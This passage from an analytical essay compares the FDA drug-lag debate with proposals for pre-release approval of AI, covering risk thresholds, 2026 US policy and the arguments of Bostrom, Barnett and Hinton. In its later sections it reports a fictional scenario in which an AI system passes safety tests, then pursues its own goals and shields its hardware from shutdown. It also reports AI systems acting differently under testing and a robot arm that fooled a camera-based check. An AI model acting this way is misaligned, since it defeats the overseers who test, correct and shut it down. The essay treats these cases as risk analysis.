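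The method appears in detail in an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*. They measure harm on a scale from 0, for full health, to 1, for death. A patient who takes a useless drug loses 0.07, an average figure for the side effects of medical treatment. A patient who misses a good drug loses the severity of the disease, which they calculate from deaths and disability among the people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. If half of the drugs in trials are good and half are useless, then:

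*expected harm per patient = ½ × 0.07 × (chance of approving a useless drug) + ½ × severity × (chance of rejecting a good one)*

The full model also counts harm during the trial, when some patients take a useless drug and everyone else waits for a good one. This harm mostly determines how large the trial should be.

The result of a trial is a score. A useless drug scores 0 on average and a good drug scores *d*, while luck spreads the scores around each average with a standard deviation of 1. The value of *d* increases with the size of the trial. With *n* patients in each group, and a good drug that improves the outcome by an eighth of a standard deviation, *d* is ⅛ × √(*n*/2). The regulator approves any drug that scores above some bar, and the bar that minimizes expected harm is

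*bar = d/2 − ln(severity ÷ 0.07) ÷ d*

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the best bar is halfway between the two averages. The more severe the disease, the lower the best bar.

For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, so *d* is 2.83. Missing a good drug is about ten times as harmful as taking a useless one, and the logarithm of that ratio is 2.32. The bar is therefore 1.42 − 0.82, or 0.60, compared with the conventional 1.96, and a useless drug clears it by luck about 27 percent of the time. For prostate cancer, the best trial has 2,414 patients in each group, so *d* is 4.34. Taking a useless drug is more harmful than missing a good one, so the logarithm is negative, at −0.34. The bar is 2.17 + 0.08, or 2.25, and a useless drug clears it 1.2 percent of the time.

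Suppose that companies test 100 useless drugs and 100 good ones for each disease, in trials of these sizes:

| Disease and bar | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer, conventional bar (1.96) | 2.5 | 19 |
| Pancreatic cancer, best bar (0.60) | 27 | 1 |
| Prostate cancer, conventional bar (1.96) | 2.5 | 1 |
| Prostate cancer, best bar (2.25) | 1.2 | 2 |

Loosening the approval standard for pancreatic cancer cuts the expected harm by about four-fifths, while tightening it for prostate cancer cuts a much smaller harm by about a fifth. In the 2019 article, the best false-approval rate is 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. In the 2015 version, it is 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.3 percent for diabetes. The conventional rate is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and too lax for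 the other five. All 25 are leading causes of death, however, and the results would be different for a list of milder diseases.

The figures for deadly diseases depend on two assumptions that favor looser approval. Montazerhodjat and Lo count the whole severity of the disease as the loss to a patient who misses a good drug, as if the drug would have cured it. If a good drug for pancreatic cancer removed only a tenth of the burden, the best false-approval rate would drop from 27 percent to about 8 percent, with the trial size unchanged. They also assume that half of the drugs in trials work. If only one in ten did, the best rate would also be about 8 percent. One in ten was Wardell's figure for drugs entering human tests, and it is too pessimistic for the final trials. With both changes, the best rate would be 1.4 percent, which is stricter than the current rule.

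The finding that the right standard depends on the disease holds under these changes. Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in the FDA's published rules of a different statistical threshold, even for the serious illnesses where the agency accepts preliminary evidence.

### Generic drugs and Covid vaccines

Mulligan tested Peltzman's argument on two later changes in regulation. The first concerned generic drugs, copies of medicines whose patents have expired. After Congress renewed the user fees for generics in 2017 and lowered the barriers to making them, more companies entered the market and prices fell. Cheaper copies also reduce the profits from inventing a drug. Mulligan's model includes that loss, and he concludes that the gains from competition exceeded it.

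This shows that market entry rules can cost buyers a great deal, but it is weak evidence on whether caution about new medicines is justified. Doctors have used a generic's active ingredient for years, so approving generics faster carries little risk of letting through a drug with unknown dangers.

The Covid vaccines of 2020 are a better test. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech began their main trial on July 27, 2020 and enrolled about 44,000 people. The FDA had asked vaccine makers for about two months of safety data after the second dose. Pfizer applied on November 20, after the main analysis had counted 170 cases of Covid, 162 of them in the placebo group. The agency authorized the vaccine on December 11 under an emergency power that requires less evidence than full approval, which followed in August 2021.

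Mulligan judges that the vaccine's accelerated approval had "unprecedented net benefits" because it improved health and changed the course of the whole economy. That is a strong case for speed in an emergency, but the FDA still required proof of efficacy. The company tested the vaccine in a very large randomized trial, and the agency then took three weeks to act on the results.

Mulligan also argues that the usual estimates leave out what patients do while they wait. Many turn to treatments that the FDA doesn't control and that may be unsafe or useless. Suppose 1,000 patients wait a year for a drug that would save 20 of them and kill five. The usual count puts the net loss from the delay at 15 lives. If 300 of the patients take an untested remedy that kills one in 100, the loss rises to 18. AIDS patients who smuggled in medicines during the 1980s were in this position. The correction depends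 on how many patients find a substitute and how dangerous it is. For an ordinary blood pressure drug, the correction may be close to zero.

### Whether America still waits for new drugs

The drug lag that Wardell measured has reversed. Grabowski and Wang report that by the mid-2000s, many commercially important drugs were reaching the United States first or at the same time as other countries. They credit shorter American reviews and efforts by American and European regulators to align their procedures. More recently, Britain authorized Pfizer's Covid vaccine nine days before the United States did, but the European Union authorized it ten days after the United States and Japan about two months after. One vaccine is too little evidence to tell how large the American lead is today.

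Critics of the FDA have therefore moved from comparing countries to estimating how much faster every regulator could be. Macias (2026), in *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*, reports an estimate that shortening the FDA's approval timeline by one year would create more than $10 trillion in value for consumers and producers. That is over 300 times the highest gain Philipson and colleagues found for the 1992 law, which shortened approval by a little more than half a year.

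The larger figure, $10 trillion, is possible only if it counts benefits to patients far into the future. At a 3 percent discount rate, it is equivalent to $300 billion a year forever. Gieringer's estimate of deaths from a one-year delay, scaled to today's population and valued at $10 million a life, comes to roughly $60–130 billion a year. Health gains other than lives saved, drug company profits, or optimistic assumptions about future drugs could account for the rest.

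A year is also longer than the review that remains after the 1992 law, since the FDA now aims to decide most applications within ten months. Saving a year would require shorter trials or starting them earlier, and the research on user fees doesn't show how that would affect patients. It supports the view that the FDA was too slow before 1992, and that reviewing the same evidence faster probably saved lives on balance. It gives no estimate of how many more harmful or useless drugs would be approved if companies collected less evidence, or of how many drugs companies never developed because trials cost too much.

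The Covid vaccine trial was large, but it produced results in less than four months because governments had placed big orders in advance, tens of thousands of people volunteered, and the virus was spreading so quickly that cases accumulated within weeks. A trial of a drug to slow dementia can take years, however quickly the FDA reviews the results, because the disease has to progress in the patients who take the placebo.

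## The case that delaying AI costs lives in the same way

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, an AI model that could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, and gave access to only a handful of partner companies. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the government was considering an executive order on such models, which would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*.

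Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, had already suggested that developers should need a government license to widely deploy the most capable models, as companies do in drug manufacturing, air travel and banking. They also cited a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of respondents supported advance approval for certain AI systems. But Hassett spoke for an administration that had promised to leave AI developers alone, and the FDA's critics answered with the argument they had used about drugs.

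### Chilson and Thierer on an FDA for AI

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, and Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, replied in Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. They say the beta-blocker delays caused thousands of deaths a year, and they repeat the argument that nobody blames officials for the "invisible graveyard". They also cite the AIDS protest of 1988, the slow start of Covid testing, and the years when the FDA kept genetic testing companies from telling customers about their health.

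Chilson and Thierer then turn to AI, which can help doctors read scans and notice rare diseases, and help researchers find drugs and match patients to clinical trials. A regulator who delayed a new model would delay all of these uses, along with many outside medicine. The two conclude that this could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a single disease.

A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while an AI model often lasts 10 to 15 months before a better one replaces it. Most of the drug's years go to research and trials, but even the ten months that the FDA allows for most reviews would use up most of a model's working life. A 30-day review would use up 7 to 10 percent of it.

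Their list of benefits needs the same correction as the timolol estimates, because hospitals would keep using the models they already had. If the current model saves 100 patients a month and a new one would save 110, delaying the new one by three months would lead to 30 more deaths, not 330. The correction matters less if the new model can do something no earlier model could, such as designing a drug for an untreatable disease. The case against delay depends mostly on uses like that.

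The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, published on the day of Hassett's remark, counted new drugs, as Peltzman had. The FDA approved 46 in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, although the number in testing had risen from around 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000. That could mean that the FDA is too slow, that companies are testing weaker candidates, or that many of the additional drugs have not finished their trials. Peltzman's critics raised the same problem with his estimate.

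Some of Chilson and Thierer's objections would apply even if delay caused no deaths. Start-ups and university laboratories can't afford the lawyers and long reviews that large companies can. AI models produce speech, so a rule that required approval before release might violate the First Amendment. They had argued in an earlier R Street Institute essay, *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, that AI has uses in every industry, so an agency that licensed it would end up regulating the whole economy. Developers also update their systems every week or even every day, and many audits would be obsolete before the auditors finished.

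Some people who argue that delaying AI costs lives would rather have voluntary testing, shared standards and early access for people who defend computer networks. The 2023 essay also relies on existing agencies, which can order companies to recall unsafe products. A recall works only if somebody notices the harm while it can still be stopped.

### The executive order of June 2

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, played down Hassett's plan. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued that the government should strengthen its own computer systems, because Chinese models would have similar abilities within six months. The draft order that followed would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch, but only if the companies agreed, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing (Görgen 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).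 President Trump still called off the signing on May 21, hours before the ceremony, because the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China.

On June 2 he signed a version with a shorter period, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Developers may let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order states that nothing in its section on these reviews authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On paper this is weaker than the 1938 drug law, which made companies file an application and let the government postpone a sale.

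In practice, the government has held models back. When Anthropic widened access to Mythos and another model, Fable, the White House imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the rule too complex to enforce and shut both models down, and Fable's users waited weeks for it to return. OpenAI delayed a release after a reported request from the White House. In a Cato Institute article, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than the FDA in some ways, because the FDA has an established process and must give technical grounds for its decisions.

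In July Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House AI adviser, repeated that there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). But the June order also creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes as the scaffolding a mandatory system would need.

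The people who lost Fable knew what they were missing, unlike most patients who waited for beta-blockers. Fable's users waited only a few weeks, whereas opponents of an AI pause worry about delays of years and about cures that nobody has discovered yet.

### Deaths before the cure

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will cost lives. He called deaths "a form of murder" if an AI that was blocked from existing could have prevented them. Murder requires an intention to kill, and legislators who vote for a pause intend to prevent deaths, so his argument doesn't justify the word. His claim about lives could still be true, because slowing AI could cause many deaths without being murder.

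Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the point more personally by speaking of relatives who died of diseases that became curable a few years later. Such deaths are a partial exception to the rule that nobody can name the victims of delay, because once a cure exists, families can identify people who died just before it came. But they usually can't tell whether anybody's decision caused the wait or whether the scientists needed that long.

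### Whether stopping a cure is a harm

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has developed the argument about living people in more detail. He opposes a 2003 argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who reasoned that the future could contain more than 10²³ human lives if humanity survives and spreads through space. The eight billion people alive today are a tiny fraction of that number, so Bostrom's argument implies that even a very small reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth more than saving all of them through faster technological progress.

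In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) first objects that nobody can predict effects so far ahead. Economists disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next 20 years, and no one would start a war for its supposed benefits a billion years from now. He then argues that Bostrom's reasoning applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid could leave a dead planet, while AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably build a civilization of their own. The loss would then be eight billion living people, which can be compared with the billions AI might cure.

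Barnett also argues that stories in which AI kills everyone assume it has extraordinary technology, and that the same technology could cure ageing.

The argument about replacement will persuade only people who think an AI civilization could be about as good as a human one. Anyone who wants human beings to exist in 500 years would still count their absence as an additional loss. The symmetry may not hold, because a system capable of both outcomes need not be equally likely to produce them. People would have to control the technology to get the cure.

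Barnett accepts that some delays would be worthwhile. He favors speed because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that a pause would barely reduce the risk. He argues that engineers and doctors made aircraft, elevators and anesthesia safer by using them widely and fixing what went wrong. The history of drugs only partly supports this argument. Wide use exposed the dangers of thalidomide, but it took a randomized trial to find those of encainide and flecainide.

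In an online debate in 2026, Barnett argued that if someone prevents a cure for cancer from being developed and he then dies of cancer, that person has harmed him, even if they prefer to call his death a "foregone benefit". An opponent answered that a patient could sue a factory that gave him cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure or an agency that refused a grant. Barnett replied that an AI pause is different because the government would use force, and that a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating has harmed the patient.

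The opponent accepted the surgeon example but thought that forcing a scientist to retire harms only the scientist. On this view, the disease kills the patients, and a policy that fails to prevent a harm needs less justification than one that inflicts it.

In the surgeon comparison, the operation is already possible and the patient is on the table, whereas a cure that AI might one day find does not yet exist and has no identified patient. A closer case is the FDA reviewer who blocked Squibb's aspirin trial in 1969. The government did use force, but against research whose result nobody knew. It seems reasonable to say that the decision cost lives, but much harder to say that the reviewer harmed any particular heart patient.

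Even if Barnett is right to call delay a harm, that doesn't settle whether to pause. A company whose AI system killed people would also have harmed them, and more clearly than a government harms patients by making them wait. If both kinds of death count as harms, the decision still depends on how many people would die each way. Barnett admits that his case depends largely on the risk being low. The surgeon in his example also endangers only the patient.

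### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom became known for warning about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the common comparison between building it and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe, while about 170,000 people die every day under present conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in the title of a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies."

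He gives the example of a patient with severe heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. Surgery could give the patient many healthy years, but the patient may die on the operating table. The decision to operate depends on the danger of the operation and how long the patient would otherwise live, and its timing depends on whether a better surgeon is likely to become available soon.

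The important difference from the drug-lag argument is that Bostrom grants that AI might kill everyone, and asks how much of that risk would be worth taking. Wardell could simply say that propranolol was good and that America should have had it sooner.

### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes the average person alive today has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30).

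He then assumes that a successful superintelligence would develop medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07 percent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If the chance of dying stays the same every year, the average remaining life is 1 divided by that chance, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a six on a die. The average remaining life would therefore be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

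Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives a person a life expectancy of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better for life expectancy when

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97*

At a 50 percent risk of death, a person would still have a life expectancy of 700 years. That falls to 42 years at a 97 percent risk and to 28 at 98 percent, which is worse than never launching.

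The same formula gives lower thresholds for smaller medical gains. It can also allow for better lives by multiplying the years after a launch by a quality factor:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest tolerable risk, same quality of life | Highest tolerable risk, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 45 years | 11 percent | 56 percent |
| 60 years | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| 200 years | 80 percent | 90 percent |
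| 1,400 years | 97 percent | 99 percent |

The first row is closest to the original drug-lag argument, in which patients get important new medicines sooner and live some years longer. If nothing else in their lives improves, they should accept a risk of at most 11 percent. The 97 percent figure applies only if AI ends ageing in time for people now alive to benefit. If a successful launch had a 1 percent chance of doing that, and otherwise left remaining life expectancy at 40 years, the tolerable risk would be about 25 percent.

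The threshold also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one now. Bostrom's later models include a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which he calls medium. At that rate, 40 expected years count as about 18, and 1,400 count as only about 33. The tolerable risk in the simple model then falls from 97 percent to 44 percent, or to 72 percent if life after the launch is twice as good. These risks are still very high, but much of the original figure depends on the value of years centuries away, which most people have never thought about.

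### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone surgery, and Bostrom's next model allows for this. Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe while people wait, but some of them die in the meantime. A further year of waiting is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than the share of people who would die that year. More exactly, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)*

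Here *m₀* is the yearly chance of death before the launch, 1/40, and *m₁* is the chance after it, 1/1,400. The rate at which the risk shrinks is *r*, which is about 0.22 if research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 20 percent | Wait if the risk starts at 50 percent |
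|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 32 percent | None | 9 years |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 3 years | 7 years |
| 90 percent | 1 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Under the model, people should therefore launch a system with a 97 percent chance of killing them only if the alternative is never launching one. If research removed a fifth of the risk each year, they should wait about ten years before launching.

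The best launch time also differs from person to person. If research removes a fifth of the risk each year, someone who expects to live five more years does best with a launch when the risk falls to 47 percent. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait until it falls to 7 percent. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of public policy recommend, the best launch date is earlier.

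Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build a sufficiently capable system, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favors moving quickly toward that point and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. If governments call one too early and nothing happens, people may refuse a later pause that matters more. Work could move to less careful countries or into military programs. Computing power could accumulate during the pause, making progress afterward sudden. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and then the cures would never arrive.

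### Whom the model counts

Bostrom's calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist and not those of future generations, who would never be born if a catastrophe killed everyone. It also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He notes that earlier work, including his own, found that even very long delays could be right if one counts future generations and the delays reduce the risk of extinction.

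Bostrom says that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse all things considered. A note before the paper's online version advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

One critic asked why a view that its own author does not endorse should be so central, and compared this to advising someone who doesn't want to die but doesn't mind killing other people. Defenders reply that governments already use a narrower view, since voters put little weight on people who may live thousands of years from now or on foreigners alive today. That describes politics fairly, but it doesn't show that such a view is a good basis for a decision that could cause human extinction.

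The mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead*, even though he is one of the existing people the model counts. He is 58 and writes that the race toward superintelligence affects his chances of reaching 65. He calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent".

The model also has only two outcomes after a launch, a long healthy life or immediate death. Some critics think a third is likely, in which a few powerful people control the AI and use it to keep everyone else in servitude. If futures worse than death are likely enough, a person could be better off without the launch even when the risk of extinction is low.

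### Killing most people to save the rest

Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A critic used this to describe a strange consequence of the arithmetic, a different bargain in which a lottery selects 97 percent of the population to die now and the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years.

Each person entering the lottery has a 3 percent chance of living another 1,400 years, which gives them a life expectancy of 42 more years. They have 40 now, so the lottery is better under the simple model, though nearly everyone would regard it as mass murder.

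The critic adds that the gamble on superintelligence is worse than the lottery for anyone who cares about the future at all. The lottery would leave about 240 million survivors, who could have children and carry on human civilization, while a launch with a 97 percent risk of extinction would probably leave nobody.

Bostrom replied that he never meant the simple model to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise under its assumptions. The model ignores how the years are distributed and that most people value extra years less when they already have many. His later models include this declining value. Applying an estimate of it that he takes from research on health preferences lowers the simple model's threshold from 97 percent to about 93 percent. He also thinks there may be moral reasons to treat killing a random group of people differently from letting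 technology advance. The lottery would make outcomes extremely unequal, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

The 97 percent figure does not apply to the later models, but the objection still does. In Bostrom's timing model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes 5 percent of what remains each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 32 percent. The average person alive today would then expect to live about 774 more years. By the critic's reasoning, the same model would justify killing about 2.6 billion people so that everyone else could live for many centuries.

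Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is also hard to reconcile with Barnett's argument about harm. Barnett holds a government responsible for the deaths that follow when it stops a technology, even though disease causes them. By that standard, a company that knowingly launched a system with a 32 percent chance of killing everyone would be at least as responsible if the system did kill everyone.

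## The case that AI differs because its risks fall on everyone

A patient who distrusts a new heart drug can avoid its dangers by refusing it, but nobody can opt out of the risk that an AI system will kill most of humanity. Someone could therefore accept everything the critics say about the FDA and still want governments to slow AI down.

### Drug approval as a minimum

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, called in October 2026 for an approval system like the FDA's, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. He was speaking on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he said that a drug company has to convince the FDA before it sells anything, at a cost of something like a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least that much. He guessed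 that a year or two remained before the situation became much worse.

Hinton thinks AI is too valuable to medicine, science and education to stop, according to another Chinese account of the interview, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He wants developers to have to show that a system is safe before release, so that the public does not have to discover afterward that it isn't. But the FDA's critics say that a cost of roughly a billion dollars, the figure that reassures Hinton, is why some drugs are never developed.

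An opinion piece in the Financial Times, *It’s time for limited, mandatory testing for AI*, also asks why AI should escape the testing that drugs need. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, is more guarded. In *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation*, it suggests applying FDA-style rules at particular points in the AI supply chain. It values the FDA model partly because companies have to produce information they would otherwise keep private or never gather. It also wants evidence of benefit, so that regulators can weigh benefits against harms.

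That request has some force against the claim that delay will cause deaths, because the expected cures are so far mostly a forecast. But it is hard to apply to a general-purpose system. The Drug Efficacy Study could check each of the few uses listed on a drug's label, but a chatbot has no such list.

Daniel Carpenter, who defends premarket approval for drugs, is also cautious about copying it for AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing plus a regulator's veto. They argue that the most capable AI models do not yet meet the conditions that make it work for drugs, but think this could change, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop. *Certified Safe* (2024) supports seriously considering an approval system but recommends several preparatory steps before a government applies one to advanced models.

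### A risk that demand leaves out

Peltzman could estimate what a drug was worth from what people paid for it because the buyer got the benefit and took the risk. Suppose a million people buy an AI product, and each would have paid $1,000 more than the price. The consumer surplus is $1 billion. Suppose the product also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people. If a life is valued at $10 million, that risk costs each person $100, or $800 billion in total. Even at a tenth of that value per life, the cost is 80 times the surplus.

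This risk would not reduce demand for the AI product, even if every buyer knew exactly how large the risk was. A drug's side effects reduce its sales because people can avoid them by refusing the drug. Refusing the AI product protects nobody as long as others buy it, so even a frightened person has no reason to pay less for it.

Antibiotics and vaccines raise the same problem. Each course of antibiotics helps bacteria become resistant, which harms later patients, and a vaccine protects people who never had it. Peltzman's method would misjudge the value of both. Demand for AI also leaves out some of the benefit. If a company uses an AI model to discover a drug, patients pay the drug company, and the AI developer's sales don't include what those patients would have paid above the drug's price. An estimate based on AI sales could therefore be too high or too low.

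One can still weigh a third-party risk by counting expected deaths, as Bostrom does in his model. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) rejects the comparison with weighing a new drug, because a drug's risks are local and AI's are global. It calls for keeping the risk of catastrophe below 0.001 percent per century.

That limit is far stricter than one based only on the deaths of people alive today would be. A 0.001 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. About 170,000 people now die each day, so a system that prevented one death in a hundred would save 80,000 people in about 47 days. The limit makes more sense if one also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, or thinks it wrong to impose such a risk on people who have not agreed to it.

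### Taking a product back

The FDA can withdraw a bad drug, so the threshold of one sixth for allowing the uncertain heart drug was based on only one year of harm. If nobody could withdraw the drug and it killed 200 people a year for 30 years, the possible harm would be 6,000 deaths, against 1,000 lives lost by waiting a year. The threshold would rise to 6,000 ÷ 7,000, or six sevenths.

Faisal Hoque argues in *You can't recall AI like a defective drug* (2026) that drug-style governance does not suit AI. But Anthropic withdrew Fable in 2026, much faster than Merck withdrew Vioxx. Information Matters notes that the government directive behind the shutdown did not concern any specific past harm, and that customers had built the model into their work within days. So an AI model can be withdrawn, but even a short withdrawal is disruptive.

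Anthropic could shut Fable down because the model ran on computers the company controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can't retrieve the copies. Thieves may also take weights that a company meant to keep private. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with a failed drug, which can sit on a shelf with little danger that anyone will use it. They ask whether regulators should therefore require approval for training a model as well as for releasing it.

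Hendrycks and colleagues describe a worse possibility in a fictional scenario. An AI system passes every safety test and is helpful for long enough that people depend on it and supervise it less. By the time it begins to pursue its own goals, turning it off would be extremely disruptive, and it has protected some of its hardware from shutdown. They note that an oil spill is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. Their remedies include an off-switch shared by several governments and a rule against using AI where shutting it down would be infeasible, such as in critical infrastructure.

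The scenario is speculative, and most AI products are more like Fable than like the system in the story. But the people deciding on a release can't count on being able to withdraw it in the cases that matter most.

Delay may also be hard to reverse. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), the blogger wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be difficult to restart. On this view, a pause would scare off investors, leaving only gradual improvements in computer chips to drive progress, and superintelligence might never arrive. Wolajacy considers that worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

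This could turn a one-year pause into a delay of many years. However, the chips, data centers, published research and prospect of profit would still exist after a pause. The people who died while waiting could not be brought back, but the survivors could resume the work, which nobody could do after an extinction.

### A trial without a control group

The arrhythmia trial exposed the danger of encainide and flecainide only because similar patients were taking a placebo. If an AI system killed everyone, there would be no comparison group.

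Trials also have trouble detecting rare reactions. If none of *n* patients has a particular reaction, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 patients without a single case therefore rules out only reactions that affect more than one person in 1,000. Showing by this method that AI meets the limit Hendrycks and colleagues want would require observing 300,000 separate worlds for a century each without a catastrophe.

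Carpenter and Ezell regard the lack of large samples and well-defined risks as perhaps the most important obstacle to an FDA for AI. Drug regulators know that many medicines damage the liver, how to detect the damage, and how often it leads to death or a transplant. Nobody has comparable figures for catastrophic risks from AI, and there may be dangers nobody has thought of. Companies try to make their models misbehave, a practice called red teaming, but the testers look for failures they can already imagine. Banks and their regulators ran similar stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis and did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

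Unlike a molecule, an AI system might also behave differently because it is being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to reduce emissions only under laboratory conditions. They also describe a robot arm that researchers were training to grasp a ball while a camera judged its success. The arm learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The researchers could see that the measurement had failed, but a more capable system could make a similar failure harder to find.

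Companies can gather some evidence about an AI model's risks without a full trial. They can test whether it finds software flaws or gives useful advice on making weapons, and can release it to a few partners first, much as drug companies begin with small trials. Nuclear regulators can assess a reactor's safety without causing accidents, because engineers can estimate the chance of one from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody yet understands large AI models well enough to calculate their risk that way.

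If "prove it is safe" in Hinton's proposal means the kind of proof that drug trials provide, no developer could meet the standard for catastrophic risk, and the rule would be a permanent ban. If the regulator accepts weaker evidence, approval would give less assurance than the word suggests. A three-year drug trial produces a result, but a pause in AI helps only if researchers use it to develop better evidence or safer systems.

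### Companies that gain from release

The critics' argument about blame applies to officials who can hold a product back. In the United States, AI models don't need an agency's approval before release, and the June 2026 order did not change that. The developer usually decides when to release a model, and it loses money by waiting.

Fortune (2026) quotes Hinton on how financial incentives affect judgment. He said that somebody with stock options who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would build a huge computer and get on with it, while somebody interested in the future of humanity might try many different approaches in the hope of developing better beings.

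The heart drug example shows how large the effect could be. Fear of blame raised an official's threshold for approving the drug from one sixth to four fifths. Suppose a company had the opposite bias and cared only a twentieth as much about a death from its product as about a life saved. It would count the 200 possible deaths as 10, and would sell the drug if the chance that it was good was above 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1 percent.

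This assumes that the company cares about the whole benefit, but companies usually collect only a small part of it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2 percent of the value of their inventions. A company that collected 2 percent of the benefits and paid for 2 percent of the harm would have the same one-sixth threshold as an impartial regulator.

The balance fails for a catastrophe because a company can't lose more than it owns. At $10 million each, eight billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most 1/80,000 of that, and no one would be left to sue. Its executives would also die, which gives them a reason to be careful, but no more reason than anyone else has to protect their own life. On Bostrom's figures, a person who considers only their own life expectancy may have reason to accept a very large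 risk.

OpenAI had shelved its newest model by October because of doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions, IT之家 reports. One company's caution does less good if its competitors continue. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, asked how likely various AI risks were to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changed. For races between developers or states, the average answer was 16.6 percent.

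The theory that officials err toward delay could still be right. If Congress created an FDA for AI, its staff would probably face the pressures that Schmidt and Miller described at the FDA. But the theory is about an agency with a veto, so it gives no reason to think that the present system is too slow.

### People who accept the deaths and still want delay

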